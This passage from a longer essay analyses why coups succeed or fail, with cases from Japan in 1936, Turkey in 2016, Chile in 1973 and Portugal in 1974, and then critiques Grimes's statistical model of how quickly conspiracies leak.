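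Japanese officers in 1936 served an emperor they regarded as divine. On 26 February a group of lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political leaders and occupied the government district. Parts of the coup attempt fit Singh's theory well. The young officers became timid whenever they met a superior, and generals who had at first sympathized with them drew back when the coup stalled. Neither side wanted to start a civil war. Earlier in the decade, a secret society of mid-ranking officers had planned to wipe out the political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas, but gave up twice when senior generals would not support it.

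But Orbach argues that in the first hours the rebels' friends in the high command were better placed than their enemies, and that some undecided officers were thinking of joining. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if the generals did not act. He rarely intervened in politics, and even the rebels thought his word was final, so no influential officer could support them after that. The revolt lasted three more days only because the generals wanted to avoid fighting in the center of the capital.

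A defender of Singh could fairly say that the emperor's order worked like a broadcast. Every officer knew that the others would obey the emperor, so they could all tell from his order which side would win. But that defender would have to accept Orbach's main point, because the order had this effect only because of what Japanese officers believed about emperors. The same order from a prime minister would not have had the same effect. In Germany, too, officers found it hard to believe that the army had turned against Hitler while he lived. Ideology limits which claims about the winner people will find credible, so the plotters' choice of message depends on it.

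### Turkey in 2016

The Turkish coup attempt of 15 July 2016 looks like a direct test of the theory, because the plotters seized the state television channel, TRT, and had a statement read on air. Cohen Yanarocak, in *Turkey's Long Month*, reports that 8,651 soldiers took part and 240 people died. The plotters' main target, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was on holiday on the coast, and the University of Birmingham's *How Turkey's President used social media to save himself* reports that he escaped a commando raid by less than half an hour.

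The statement on TRT had little effect. A law professor in Istanbul told The Japan Times (2016) that nobody seemed to listen to it, because people were getting their news online. Erdoğan could not reach a studio, so he made a video call on an aide's phone and asked people to go into the streets. A presenter on the private channel CNN Türk held her phone up to the camera to show the call. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

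Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on seizing the broadcasting station is outdated. In a country with dozens of channels and widespread internet access, plotters can no longer silence the other side, so they have to out-argue it, as Yeltsin did in 1991. He also thinks Singh underrated street protest.

Singh called the Turkish attempt a textbook failure and blamed how the plotters handled television. They made a newscaster read an anonymous statement, when a general who appeared in person would have seemed sure of winning. They also left CNN Türk on the air until after Erdoğan had spoken on it by phone. On the novelty of that call, *Facetiming the Coup* (Healy 2016) notes that the Spanish king needed television just as much in 1981, and nobody thought it remarkable that he had "used technology" to stop a coup.

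Singh's answer is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the theory. If plotters hold a station and lose, one can always find fault with the broadcast afterwards, and if they win, one can conclude that it was good enough. A fair test would have judges rate the messages before learning the outcomes. Nobody seems to have done this for more than a few cases.

Other explanations of the Turkish failure don't depend on the broadcast. SETA's *July 15 Revisited*, from a Turkish institute close to the government, reports the author Koçak's argument that orders did not reach units properly and the chain of command broke down. Koçak gives more weight to the lack of public support, unlike the coups of 1960 and 1971, which parts of the press and the political class had backed. *Turkey* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points to the ruling party's money and its control over conventional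 and social media, which helped it bring its supporters out. On that account, Erdoğan's call worked because he had a party organization ready to act on it.

Tucker predicted from the Turkish case that if social media make it harder to control information in the first hours, more coups should fail, and those that succeed should need more committed people before they start. A larger group is harder to hide. Potential plotters should notice these difficulties and try less often. Later events do not fit the prediction of fewer attempts well. Between 2019 and 2023 soldiers took power in Myanmar, Sudan, Mali, Guinea, Chad and Burkina Faso. However, Tucker expected the effect to be strongest where most people use social media, and in several of these countries relatively few did.

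### Capturing the leader

Erdoğan's escape and Yeltsin's freedom suggest that detaining key people matters more to a coup than seizing radio stations. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) tested this by recording whether plotters detained the country's leader at any point in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, 193 of which succeeded. With other factors held at typical values, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, and those who did not had about 25%.

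A captured leader cannot rally loyal units or call people into the streets, and plotters can put him on television to show that resistance is pointless. In Mali in 2020, soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who then announced his resignation on national television. Matthews compares two coup attempts to show how a guard can prevent capture. In Saigon in 1960, rebels took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace until loyal divisions arrived. In Dhaka in 1975, President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman had a militia of 30,000 men but no guard unit at his house, and a squad of soldiers reached him almost at once and killed him. Across the data, plotters captured the leader in an estimated 56% of attempts where he had no presidential guard and 28% where he had one.

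The gap between 84% and 25% probably overstates the effect of capture. Plotters with many friends in the army will find it easier to reach the president and to win, so capture may partly be a sign of strength they already had. Matthews partly accounts for this by considering whether a general led the coup. He also counts a leader as captured if the plotters detained him at any time during the attempt, which will include some leaders who surrendered when the coup had nearly succeeded.

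Moscow is an exception to the pattern, since the committee held Gorbachev, the head of state it meant to replace, from the first day and still lost. Yeltsin, a rival president with his own government, a building and a working telephone, remained free. He had prepared for a coup, with a secret defence committee and a reserve government near Sverdlovsk, some 1,400 kilometres from Moscow. Officers who wanted to know whether anyone was resisting could see that Yeltsin was.

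## Coups that went to plan: Chile 1973 and Portugal 1974

The Chilean armed forces controlled the country by mid-afternoon on 11 September 1973, although, unlike the Moscow committee, they had failed to catch the head of state, President Salvador Allende, at his house. On 25 April 1974 a movement of Portuguese captains ended a 48-year-old dictatorship in less than a day, although the secret police held out in the centre of Lisbon until the next morning. Both coups seem to contradict the claim that complicated secret plans break down when they are carried out. In each country a rising against the same government had failed within the previous three months, so we can ask what had changed.

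### The tank revolt in Santiago

Allende, a socialist, had won the presidency in 1970 with just over a third of the vote. His opponents needed a two-thirds majority to impeach him, but in the March 1973 congressional elections his coalition took 43.4% of the vote and gained seats. The next presidential election was not until 1976, and some of his opponents turned to the army.

On 29 June Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper drove into central Santiago with sixteen armoured vehicles and eighty men, and opened fire on the defence ministry and the presidential palace, La Moneda. The army had discovered the plot a week earlier, and the government had arrested nine people. Souper had just learned that he would lose his command, so he had little to gain by waiting. No other regiment joined him. General Carlos Prats, the commander of the army, gathered troops from nearby barracks. Officers at one school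 told him they did not want to fire on fellow soldiers, but they came out when he insisted. He walked up to the tanks and ordered their crews to surrender.

The revolt was over by about noon, and 22 people died. In a memo to President Richard Nixon, his adviser Henry Kissinger called it "isolated and poorly coordinated" and noted that the heads of all three services had stayed loyal. The memo appears in the National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023), a history based on declassified US records.

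Officers who were still plotting learned from Souper's failure who had obeyed Prats. Army intelligence studied the weapons loyal troops had used and the positions they had fired from. Allende had called on Santiago's workers to occupy their factories, and their response convinced the plotters that the factory districts were weak. Above all, the plotters learned that one regiment could not bring down the government while the army's commander opposed it.

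### Clearing the chain of command

A CIA source reported that the plotters had chosen 7 July for another attempt but postponed it because Prats opposed a coup and they could not line up the main regiments in Santiago. By late July they had nearly finished their plan. The CIA's Santiago office thought the plotters could remove Prats only by abducting or killing him, and that they would find this hard. A group led by another general had shot Prats's predecessor, René Schneider, in October 1970, and the memory still troubled the plotters.

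Prats resigned after a truckers' strike paralysed the country in August, right-wing newspapers attacked him, and the wives of some of his generals protested outside his house. Mario Sepúlveda and Guillermo Pickering, the generals who had helped him put down Souper's revolt, left their posts at about the same time. On 25 August the US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Prats's departure had removed "the main factor mitigating against a coup". Six days later, American sources in the Chilean army reported that the key regimental commanders in Santiago had promised their support.

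Allende responded to the warning of 29 June by making Prats defence minister as well as army commander in August, but this tied the government's safety even more closely to one man. The revolt had also misled him about Augusto Pinochet, who replaced Prats. Pinochet had brought an infantry regiment to the palace that day to fight the rebels, so Allende had good reason to think him loyal. The plotters had doubts about Pinochet, and in July they had wanted a different general to succeed Prats. The evidence on when he joined them conflicts. Some accounts place him among the hardliners by mid-July, while the CIA reported on 8 September only that he had promised not to oppose the navy.

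The plotters dealt with the other services in similar ways. Gustavo Leigh, who became commander of the air force on 17 August, joined the coup. Admiral José Toribio Merino took over the navy from its commander, an Allende loyalist, after the plotters cut off the commander's telephone and sabotaged his cars. General César Mendoza brought in the Carabineros, the national police, although their director stayed loyal and went to the palace to join Allende. The service chiefs approved a finished plan at secret meetings on 1 and 2 September and set the coup for the 10th, later moving it to the 11th. The coup has served as an analogy for a sudden loss of control to AI, but it took months to prepare.

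### 11 September 1973

By about six in the morning the navy had taken the port of Valparaíso. By eight the army had closed most of Santiago's radio and television stations, and at half past eight the armed forces and the Carabineros broadcast a joint declaration. Allende tried to telephone Pinochet and Leigh, but neither answered. At first he believed that only part of the navy had rebelled, and he told a reporter that the plotters must have imprisoned Pinochet.

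Several things went wrong for the plotters. The Carabineros had orders to arrest Allende at his house, but he heard that the navy had taken Valparaíso and reached the palace before they could. He used one of the last friendly radio stations to broadcast a farewell speech. Soldiers advancing on the palace had to retreat under fire from his bodyguards on the rooftops until helicopters came to support them. When Leigh ordered an air strike, he learned that the jets were forty minutes away. They hit the palace at around noon, and ground troops then fought their way in. Allende shot himself at about two o'clock. Half an hour later the armed forces announced that they controlled the country, about eight and a half hours after the navy took Valparaíso.

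Patrick Ryan, an American officer stationed in Valparaíso, reported that the coup had been "close to perfect", referring only to how the armed forces took power. Pinochet's government went on to torture and murder its opponents for years.

### What the Americans knew and did

The plotters failed to keep their date secret. A Chilean officer told the US embassy that they had withheld it from their American supporters, but on 8 September both the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the coup would come on the 10th. The next day an informant fleeing the country telephoned Jack Devine, a CIA officer in Santiago, and gave him the new date. Devine's report included the time of the first broadcast, the radio station, and the plan for the Carabineros to seize Allende. The US government therefore had an important part of the plan at least a day before the coup, but the leak did the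 plotters no harm because Washington wanted Allende gone.

The US government had worked for years to weaken Allende. The CIA tried to instigate a coup in 1970, and after he took office the government approved $7 million in covert support for his opponents, according to testimony to the Church Committee, the US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. In the spring of 1973 the CIA's Santiago office wanted to push the Chilean military to act. The State Department and more cautious CIA officials in Washington held it back, partly because they doubted the army would do so.

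The records collected by the National Security Archive do not show Americans planning the coup or taking part in the fighting. Donald Winters, a CIA officer in Chile at the time, recalled that "we were not in on planning", but he added that the agency's contacts let the military know where the United States stood. On the night of 10 September one of the plotters asked an American official whether the United States would help if things went badly, and the official promised only to pass on the question. Officials in Washington had already decided to stay out of a coup that looked likely to succeed, and they had asked the CIA to consider what could be done if a coup they welcomed began to fail. The CIA later told Congress that it had found no information linking it to Allende's death.

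Kissinger told Nixon five days after the coup, "We didn't do it," then added, "I mean we helped them." On this evidence, American help is one reason Allende had so few defenders by September, but it does not explain why the plan worked on the day.

### A conspiracy that held votes

Portugal had been fighting independence movements in its African colonies since 1961, and by 1974 about 150,000 young men were doing compulsory military service. In July 1973 the government tried to fix a shortage of officers by letting conscript officers join the regular army after one year at the Military Academy and six months of further training. Career officers had spent four years there, and captains feared for their seniority. *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS* (Pimentel, 2024) traces how this professional grievance turned into a coup. In September, 136 officers met at a farm and signed a petition. In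 November a lieutenant colonel told a meeting of 45 that signatures would achieve nothing and only a military coup would work. The movement rejected the idea on 1 December by 173 votes to 11.

The officers changed their minds over the winter. In late February, their leaders had several drafts of a political programme and decided to consult the officers to seek a consensus, according to 50 Anos 25 de Abril's *A reunião de Cascais, 5 de março de 1974* (2024). On 5 March, 197 officers met at Cascais, near Lisbon. A programme was approved by 112 of them, and the meeting backed the leaders in preparing a coup. The movement now called itself the Armed Forces Movement (MFA).

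Far more people knew the secret than Machiavelli's limit of three or four, and it leaked. In November the political police, the DGS, listened to a call in which one captain told another how to reach the movement's committee. In January they intercepted a colonel's hint of a coup. Pimentel gives several reasons why they did not act. They were used to hunting communists and other civilians, and they worked closely with the army in Africa. Their head of intelligence, Álvaro Pereira de Carvalho, said he had opposed spying on officers because it would spoil that cooperation. He also complained that the government had directed his attention to a far-right plot by a group of generals. Some policemen may have hoped that a coup would reform the regime.

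### The march from Caldas da Rainha

In February 1974 General António de Spínola, the deputy chief of the general staff, published a book that called for a referendum in the colonies. On 15 March the prime minister, Marcello Caetano, dismissed Spínola and his superior, Francisco da Costa Gomes, after both stayed away from a ceremony of loyalty to the government. The next day an infantry regiment marched on Lisbon from Caldas da Rainha, north of the city. Its leaders supported Spínola, and the MFA's committee had not ordered the march. Historians disagree on whether Spínola's supporters were trying to take over the movement or their rivals wanted them out of the way. The regiment got close to the capital, found that no other unit had joined it, and turned back. *Calm again in Portugal* (1974), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said that 200 marchers were in custody, along with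 another 20 to 30 officers from the Lisbon area.

Hardly anyone had tried to stop the regiment on its way. Three days earlier, 130 naval officers had agreed on "active neutrality" towards any rising. When a naval training unit received orders to intercept the column, it sent a force to the motorway but let the column pass, according to a naval officers' account held at the Centro de Documentação 25 de Abril. The Communist Party's paper, in an issue republished by the PCP (2006), reported that the marchers had fraternised with other troops on the road. The party had an interest in believing this, but the naval officers' account is consistent with the report.

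Caetano saw the regiment's failure as a success for his government, and on 28 March he blamed the rising on the thoughtlessness, and perhaps naivety, of some officers. Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, the major who planned the next attempt, recalled that the regime had "peace of mind" because it thought it had defeated Spínola's faction. But the march had shown only that one regiment could not win alone. The officers who had let the column through, several of whom belonged to the movement, also knew that the government's orders had not been obeyed.

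The plotters became much more careful about secrecy, and they now had a deadline. In Notícias ao Minuto's *25th of April. The odds of the coup and why the 25th*, Otelo says he expected the police to round up left-wing activists before 1 May and then start questioning the imprisoned officers. The coup therefore had to happen in the last full week of April, and on a weekday because the barracks emptied at weekends.

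The same article reports the odds the plotters thought they had, which lists of coups leave out. When Vítor Alves, another of the leaders, asked Otelo about the chances of success, Otelo said 80%. Alves replied that he would have been happy with 20%. Vítor Crespo, the navy's representative, thought failure more likely than success and moved his family to a friend's house. These are memories from forty years later, but they suggest that men in the same plot accepted quite different risks.

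### 25 April 1974

At 22:55 on 24 April a Lisbon radio station played "E Depois do Adeus", Portugal's Eurovision entry that year, as the signal to begin. At 00:20 another station played José Afonso's "Grândola, Vila Morena" to confirm that the operation was going ahead. The songs gave the units common knowledge that the coup had begun, which the generals in Berlin in July 1944 never had.

From about three in the morning, units took the army's regional headquarters in Lisbon, the television studios, two radio stations and the airport. A column from the cavalry school at Santarém, under Captain Salgueiro Maia, drove to the square where the ministries stood. The Câmara Municipal de Lisboa's *25 lugares de abril* (2020) reports that the movement's signals officers had secretly laid a telephone line to its command post and were listening to the regime's leaders and security forces. Just after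 three they heard the army minister assure the defence minister that all was quiet. The previous afternoon the police had warned an under-secretary that someone was diverting radio equipment from an artillery barracks and that there was unusual activity at Santarém, but he had done nothing.

At about five the head of the DGS woke Caetano to tell him that a revolution was under way. Otelo learned of the call from the wiretap and described it in Notícias ao Minuto's *At the MFA Post listening to the "rabbit" Marcello*. Caetano asked whether he should go to Monsanto, the air force base where he had waited out the March rising. The police chief replied that Caetano had been there last time, and sent him to the National Guard barracks in Largo do Carmo, a square in central Lisbon. After March the general staff and the police had drawn up a defence plan with Monsanto as the government's refuge,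 so the police chief was abandoning the regime's main precaution against a second rising.

The government still had forces that could have fought. A frigate in the river received orders to shell Maia's men, but an officer on board refused to fire, and the crew supported him. At about ten, Maia walked towards a column of government tanks with a white handkerchief and proposed talks. The column's commander, Brigadier Junqueira dos Reis, ordered a junior officer to open fire and arrested him when he refused. He then ordered the tank gunners to fire, but they also refused.

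Maia's column then surrounded the Carmo barracks, and government troops tried to surround Maia until a cavalry squadron from Estremoz came to his aid. After an ultimatum and bursts of fire at the front of the building, Caetano agreed to surrender, but only to Spínola, so that power would not "fall into the street". He left in an armoured vehicle that evening. The magazine Manchete (1974) wrote that the fallen government had put up almost no resistance.

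Parts of the plan went wrong. An infantry regiment that had promised two companies to seize the DGS headquarters and free the political prisoners at Caxias backed out the day before, and some of its men turned up on the government's side. Marines went to the headquarters in the morning expecting it to be nearly empty, but found it full of armed police and left. At 20:20 the police fired on a crowd outside, hitting 45 people and killing four, and did not surrender until the next morning. Early in the day the army minister had mistaken Maia's column for a government force and asked it for protection, but Maia waited for a senior officer to make the arrest, and the minister escaped with several colleagues. Civilians also ignored the MFA's broadcasts asking them to stay at home, according to the Museu do Aljube's *April 25, 1974*, but this helped the rebels.

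### Planning, room for error and defenders

Both successful coups were carefully planned. Garcia dos Santos, who ran communications for the MFA, remembered the Portuguese coup as a classic military operation with written orders, codes and timings. The best evidence that planning mattered is the difference between the two Portuguese risings, which were only forty days apart. Few soldiers can have changed their minds about the regime in that time, and almost nobody was willing to fight for it either time. But one regiment came out in March, while in April units across the country moved within the same few hours. The regime had few defenders, but it did not fall until someone coordinated its opponents.

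Crespo believed that the movement would not have won without the wiretaps. They helped the rebels find Caetano, and the rebels also sent false orders over the government's own radio networks. But the wiretaps played no part when the gunners disobeyed a brigadier who ordered them in person to shoot at Maia.

In Chile, the plan and the balance of forces both changed between June and September, which makes their effects harder to separate. In June, officers who did not want to shoot at fellow soldiers obeyed Prats and marched against the rebels. By September the army's commander was on the rebels' side, so the same habit of obedience helped the coup. The plotters evidently thought the commander's support was what mattered, because they had a nearly finished plan in late July and did not use it until Prats had gone.

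Both plans could also survive mistakes. The July 1944 plot depended on Hitler's death, but the Chilean and Portuguese plotters had several ways to win. If a plan has ten independent objectives, each with a 90% chance of success, it succeeds 35% of the time when it needs all ten and 93% of the time when any eight are enough. Real objectives are not interchangeable, and losing the airport might matter less than losing the radio.

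Much of this tolerance came from strength. The Chilean plotters could still succeed after missing Allende at his house because they had tanks and jets to take the palace. The MFA could leave the DGS headquarters until last because it held only about 200 men, with no army behind them. Maia had no such advantage when he walked towards the tanks. If the gunners had obeyed the order to fire, he would probably have died, and the coup might have become a battle. António Rosado da Luz, an officer who was with him later in the day, counted this as one of only two moments when one side came close to starting a war.

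Allende had many supporters, but few were armed or organised, and they managed only scattered resistance when he called on them to defend the government. Caetano had cavalry, a warship, the National Guard and the police, but many of his soldiers would not shoot. In both countries, the government could no longer rely on its soldiers to defend it.

These coups ran smoothly in the sense that the plotters could absorb what went wrong. They succeeded mostly because the balance of forces on the day favored them, and the plans mainly helped by bringing that strength out all at once. Neither plot depended on a long chain of well-kept secrets. Foreign intelligence officers knew the date of the Chilean coup, and hundreds of Portuguese officers had voted on whether to have one. Both plots survived because most of the people who found out did not want to stop them, and the few who might have done so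 did not take the warning seriously.

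## How long a group can keep a secret

Hundreds of Portuguese officers knew about the plot of April 1974 for months, far more than Machiavelli's limit of three or four. To judge whether they were lucky, we need the leak rate, the chance per person per year that a conspirator gives the secret away. Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to measure it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, in order to test popular conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

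### Grimes's model

Grimes assumes that conspirators generally try to keep quiet, that any of them may leak on purpose or by accident, and that one leak ends the conspiracy. He leaves out exposure by outsiders. Let N be the number of conspirators and p the leak rate. Each person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore

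φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks happen at random and at a steady rate. The chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × φ)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory in 1998. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one-half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, 6 × φ = 0.693, so φ is about 0.116. With 30,000 people, that gives a leak rate p of 4.09 in a million.

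| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates because it is the kindest to conspirators. For the moon landings he took NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 people, which gives

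φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^411,000 ≈ 0.81

The chance of exposure reaches 95% after 3.68 years, when exp(−0.81 × t) falls to 0.05. By the same method, a cancer cure hidden by the 714,000 employees of eight drug companies would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.17 years, and a vaccine cover-up by 22,000 people at two public health bodies within 34.78 years.

The paper's summary goes further, stating that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. That conclusion depends on a strict standard, which treats a conspiracy as untenable once its chance of exposure passes 5%. In Grimes's model, a conspiracy of 1,000 people has a 5% chance of exposure after about 13 years but takes more than 700 years to reach 95%.

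### What the three scandals can support

There are only three cases, and their leak rates differ by a factor of 60. Even if Grimes had the right number of people for PRISM, a single exposure would be weak evidence of the leak rate, because a secret may come out early by bad luck. If the chance of exposure within six years was 10% rather than 50%, the leak rate would be about seven times lower.

Grimes's start date for the Tuskegee secret is also disputed. He used 1947, when the study's doctors were withholding penicillin they knew would work. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the doctors had deceived their patients since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. This would lower the Tuskegee leak rate to about 2.6 in a million and lengthen the moon-landing estimate from 3.7 years to about 4.6. Hagen concludes that nobody can safely dismiss a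 theory about several thousand people keeping a secret for four decades, since it has happened. One example shows only that such a secret is possible, but Grimes's own model, with his original leak rate, gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

The larger problem is that Grimes counted the whole staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. He did this deliberately, since a larger N gives a lower p, but he then counted everyone at NASA too. The two errors cancel out only if the same share of each workforce knew the secret, because the time to exposure depends mainly on N × p. Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people would have had to know that the landings were fake. If 300 people at each agency knew the secret, the PRISM leak rate would be about 0.04% per person per year, and a fake moon landing would take 26 years, rather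 than 3.68, to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, adds that no conspirator exposed any of the three scandals. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all discovered wrongdoing by others and reported it. Hagen partly defends Grimes, because the three men worked inside the institutions concerned and an employee is more likely than a stranger to discover a secret. But p then measures how often colleagues notice and speak up, and the number of people in a position to notice depends more on how the work is organised than on how many people the institution employs.

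### Two errors in the mathematics

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die. In one example, a group of 5,000 conspirators with a leak rate of 5 in a million halves every ten years. The chance that their secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this chance cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes had calculated the chance at each date as if the group had always been as small as it was then.

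Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, agreed that the method was wrong and that the mistake made conspiracies look safer than they are. He said the main results were unaffected because they assumed groups of constant size. The science writer Martin Robbins answered that the conclusions held only because Grimes had tested the model on cases too short for deaths to matter. Apart from the shrinking groups, Robbins argued, the paper's only original contribution was a leak rate that the data could not support. Bauch thought that three estimates of the rate were better than none. Robbins made similar criticisms in an article for Little Atoms, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), and noted that people can leak secrets after death, through papers found in an attic.

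Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. With this change, the chance of exposure in the example rises and levels off near 30%.

The other error affects the moon-landing figure. Grimes uses φ as a number of leaks per year, but φ is a probability, so his formula never allows an average of more than one leak a year. Even if all eight billion people on Earth shared a secret, the formula would give it a 37% chance of lasting a year. If p is each person's average number of leaks per year, 411,000 people would produce an average of 411,000 × 0.00000409 = 1.68 leaks a year, and the chance of exposure would reach 95% after about 1.8 years, about half as long as Grimes estimated.

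The same problem explains a difference between his two papers. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes kept almost the same leak rate but measured time in weeks, which raised the maximum from one leak a year to one a week. He calculated that 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks, compared with about three years under the yearly formula.

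This ceiling matters only for very large groups. A group of a few dozen people averages far less than one leak per year, so both versions give nearly the same answer. The choice of leak rate affects that answer much more.

### Small plots

Plots against governments are usually much smaller and shorter than the secrets Grimes studied. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that, at Grimes's leak rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. That rate is far too low for a group of army officers because it is an average over people who mostly had no secret to tell.

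The leak rate per person would be higher if it counted only people who knew the secret. If only the 28 FBI agents who analysed hair samples knew about the problems at the laboratory, the rate was about 0.4% a year. Coups allow another rough estimate. About 24% of the plots in the Cline Center's data came to light before their launch. If the typical plot had 50 members and lasted six months, the leak rate would be about 1.1% a year. If it had 20 members and lasted three months, the rate would be about 5.5%. Nobody knows the typical size, some of these plots came to light through police work, and plots that nobody discovered would lower the rate, but 1% a year is a more reasonable starting point for plotters than 4 in a million.

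At a leak rate of 1% per person per year, a plot of 50 people has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one leak in a year and a 1 − 0.99^(50/12) ≈ 4% chance in a month. The table gives the chances for other sizes and durations.

| People who know | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 4% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 34% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

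The risk of a leak depends on person-years, the number of people multiplied by the time each has known. Fifty people who know for a month carry the same risk as five who know for ten months, so it helps to tell people late. Suppose a plot takes a year to prepare and needs 50 people on the day. If all 50 know from the start, the chance of a leak is 40%. If five know from the start and the other 45 join at an even pace through the year, it is 24%. If the 45 learn of the plot only in the last month, it is 8%.

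Machiavelli also advised plotters to ask people late, though he thought this made a plot nearly safe. Asking late helps less if the greatest danger comes when a plotter first asks someone to join. If each of the 45 recruits has a 1% chance of going straight to the police, there is a 36% chance that at least one will do so, however late the plotters ask. Asking late then mainly gives the police less time to act.

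### Compartments

Plotters can also limit what each person knows. L. Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described how planners split up secret operations so that any one leak would reveal little. Hagen uses this account to argue that a conspiracy's structure matters as much as its size. Dentith notes that some participants may be lackeys or may not realise they are taking part in a conspiracy at all. The soldiers who received the Valkyrie orders were in that position.

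If only five of a plot's 50 members know its purpose, the chance that one of them reveals it within a year is about 5%. The other 45 can still give away their own parts, and an investigator who collects enough of them may work out the rest.

Grimes rejects the idea that dividing a conspiracy into compartments could rescue the theories he was testing. He argues that a handful of scientists could not fake a result for long, because other scientists would check it and have to either join the conspiracy or expose it. Hagen doubts that scientists check so thoroughly, especially when they expected the result. Either way, the argument applies to claims that outsiders can test, such as whether a vaccine is safe, whereas officers outside a coup plot have no routine way to check what their colleagues are planning.

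Plotters can limit who knows about a plan so that fewer people are able to betray it in advance. But they cannot count on the loyalty of the people left out when those people learn the truth, as Olbricht's staff officers did in July 1944.

### Discipline and the reward for talking

In both Grimes's model and the table above, each conspirator has a fixed chance of leaking each year, independent of the others. Ross questions this assumption because someone who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it, and because conspirators can threaten one another into silence.

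Suppose that half of all 50-member plots are disciplined, with a leak rate of 0.1% per member per year, and half are careless, with a rate of 1.9%. The average rate is still 1%, but 39% of these plots would keep their secret for five years, compared with 8% if every plot had a rate of 1%. Almost all the plots that lasted would be disciplined, so a secret that has already lasted a long time is more likely to last another year than a new one is.

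The leak rate can also change during a plot. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith 2022) discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when a conspirator would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Dentith points out that both can change, for example when a new government would welcome revelations about the old one. A coup plotter's information is worth much more before the launch than after a victory. Plotters also have more reason to defect if they expect to fail, so plots that look likely to succeed should be easier to keep secret. If so, some plots leak because they already look likely to fail, and a list of exposed plots will make leaks look more damaging than they are.

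### The argument from loose lips

Philosophers have argued over whether large secrets can last at all, mostly because they want to know when to dismiss a conspiracy theory. Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the belief that hidden groups control everything that happens, arguing that nothing ever goes exactly as intended. This is close to Clausewitz's point about friction. Hagen replies that Popper's argument counts only against conspiracies that are supposed to control everything.

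Brian Keeley's 1999 essay *Of Conspiracy Theories* considers the claim that officials of a federal agency were involved in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Keeley found it impossible to believe that none of them would have told the press, a lover or a relative. He argued that modern bureaucracies contain too many people with too many aims for anyone to keep a damaging secret in them for long. Hagen calls this incredulity rather than evidence. If an official did confess to a lover, the public would probably never hear of it, or would hear only a rumour.

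Ross calls this kind of reasoning the argument from loose lips and separates three versions of it. The epistemic version, which Ross finds in Keeley, holds that people who know how many ways a large conspiracy could come to light have, at first sight, no good reason to believe in one. The alethic version, from the Greek word for truth, makes the stronger claim that theories about large conspiracies are false, because any such conspiracy would have come out by now. Grimes's calculation is the statistical version, which gives the probability that a conspiracy of a given size would have come out after a given time.

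According to Ross, the first two versions do not work against new conspiracies, because nothing in them shows that exposure comes quickly. The statistical version can be applied to new conspiracies that are large enough. None of the three rules out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit more people. Before launch, most coup plots are new and fairly small, so the argument from loose lips is weakest against the plots that governments fear. The case for expecting these plots to leak has to rest on the higher leak rates of people who know the whole plan.

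David Coady, another philosopher, rejects the argument that conspiracies fail because they come to light. He thinks the people who make it have no reason to believe that most conspiracies come to light, and that exposure would not prove failure anyway.

The first objection is that nobody can calculate what share of conspiracies come out, because the ones that are still secret can't be counted. Grimes admits that relying on exposed cases may make p too high. He thinks his other assumptions more than make up for this, since he overcounted the people involved and even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Ross answers that more cases would not help, because any new case would also be a secret that got out. Secrets that last may differ from those that don't, for instance through harsher punishments or more careful recruiting. Ross also sees no practical way to measure the leak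 rate by experiment, since researchers cannot threaten volunteers with ruin to see whether they will talk.

### Leaks that nobody believes

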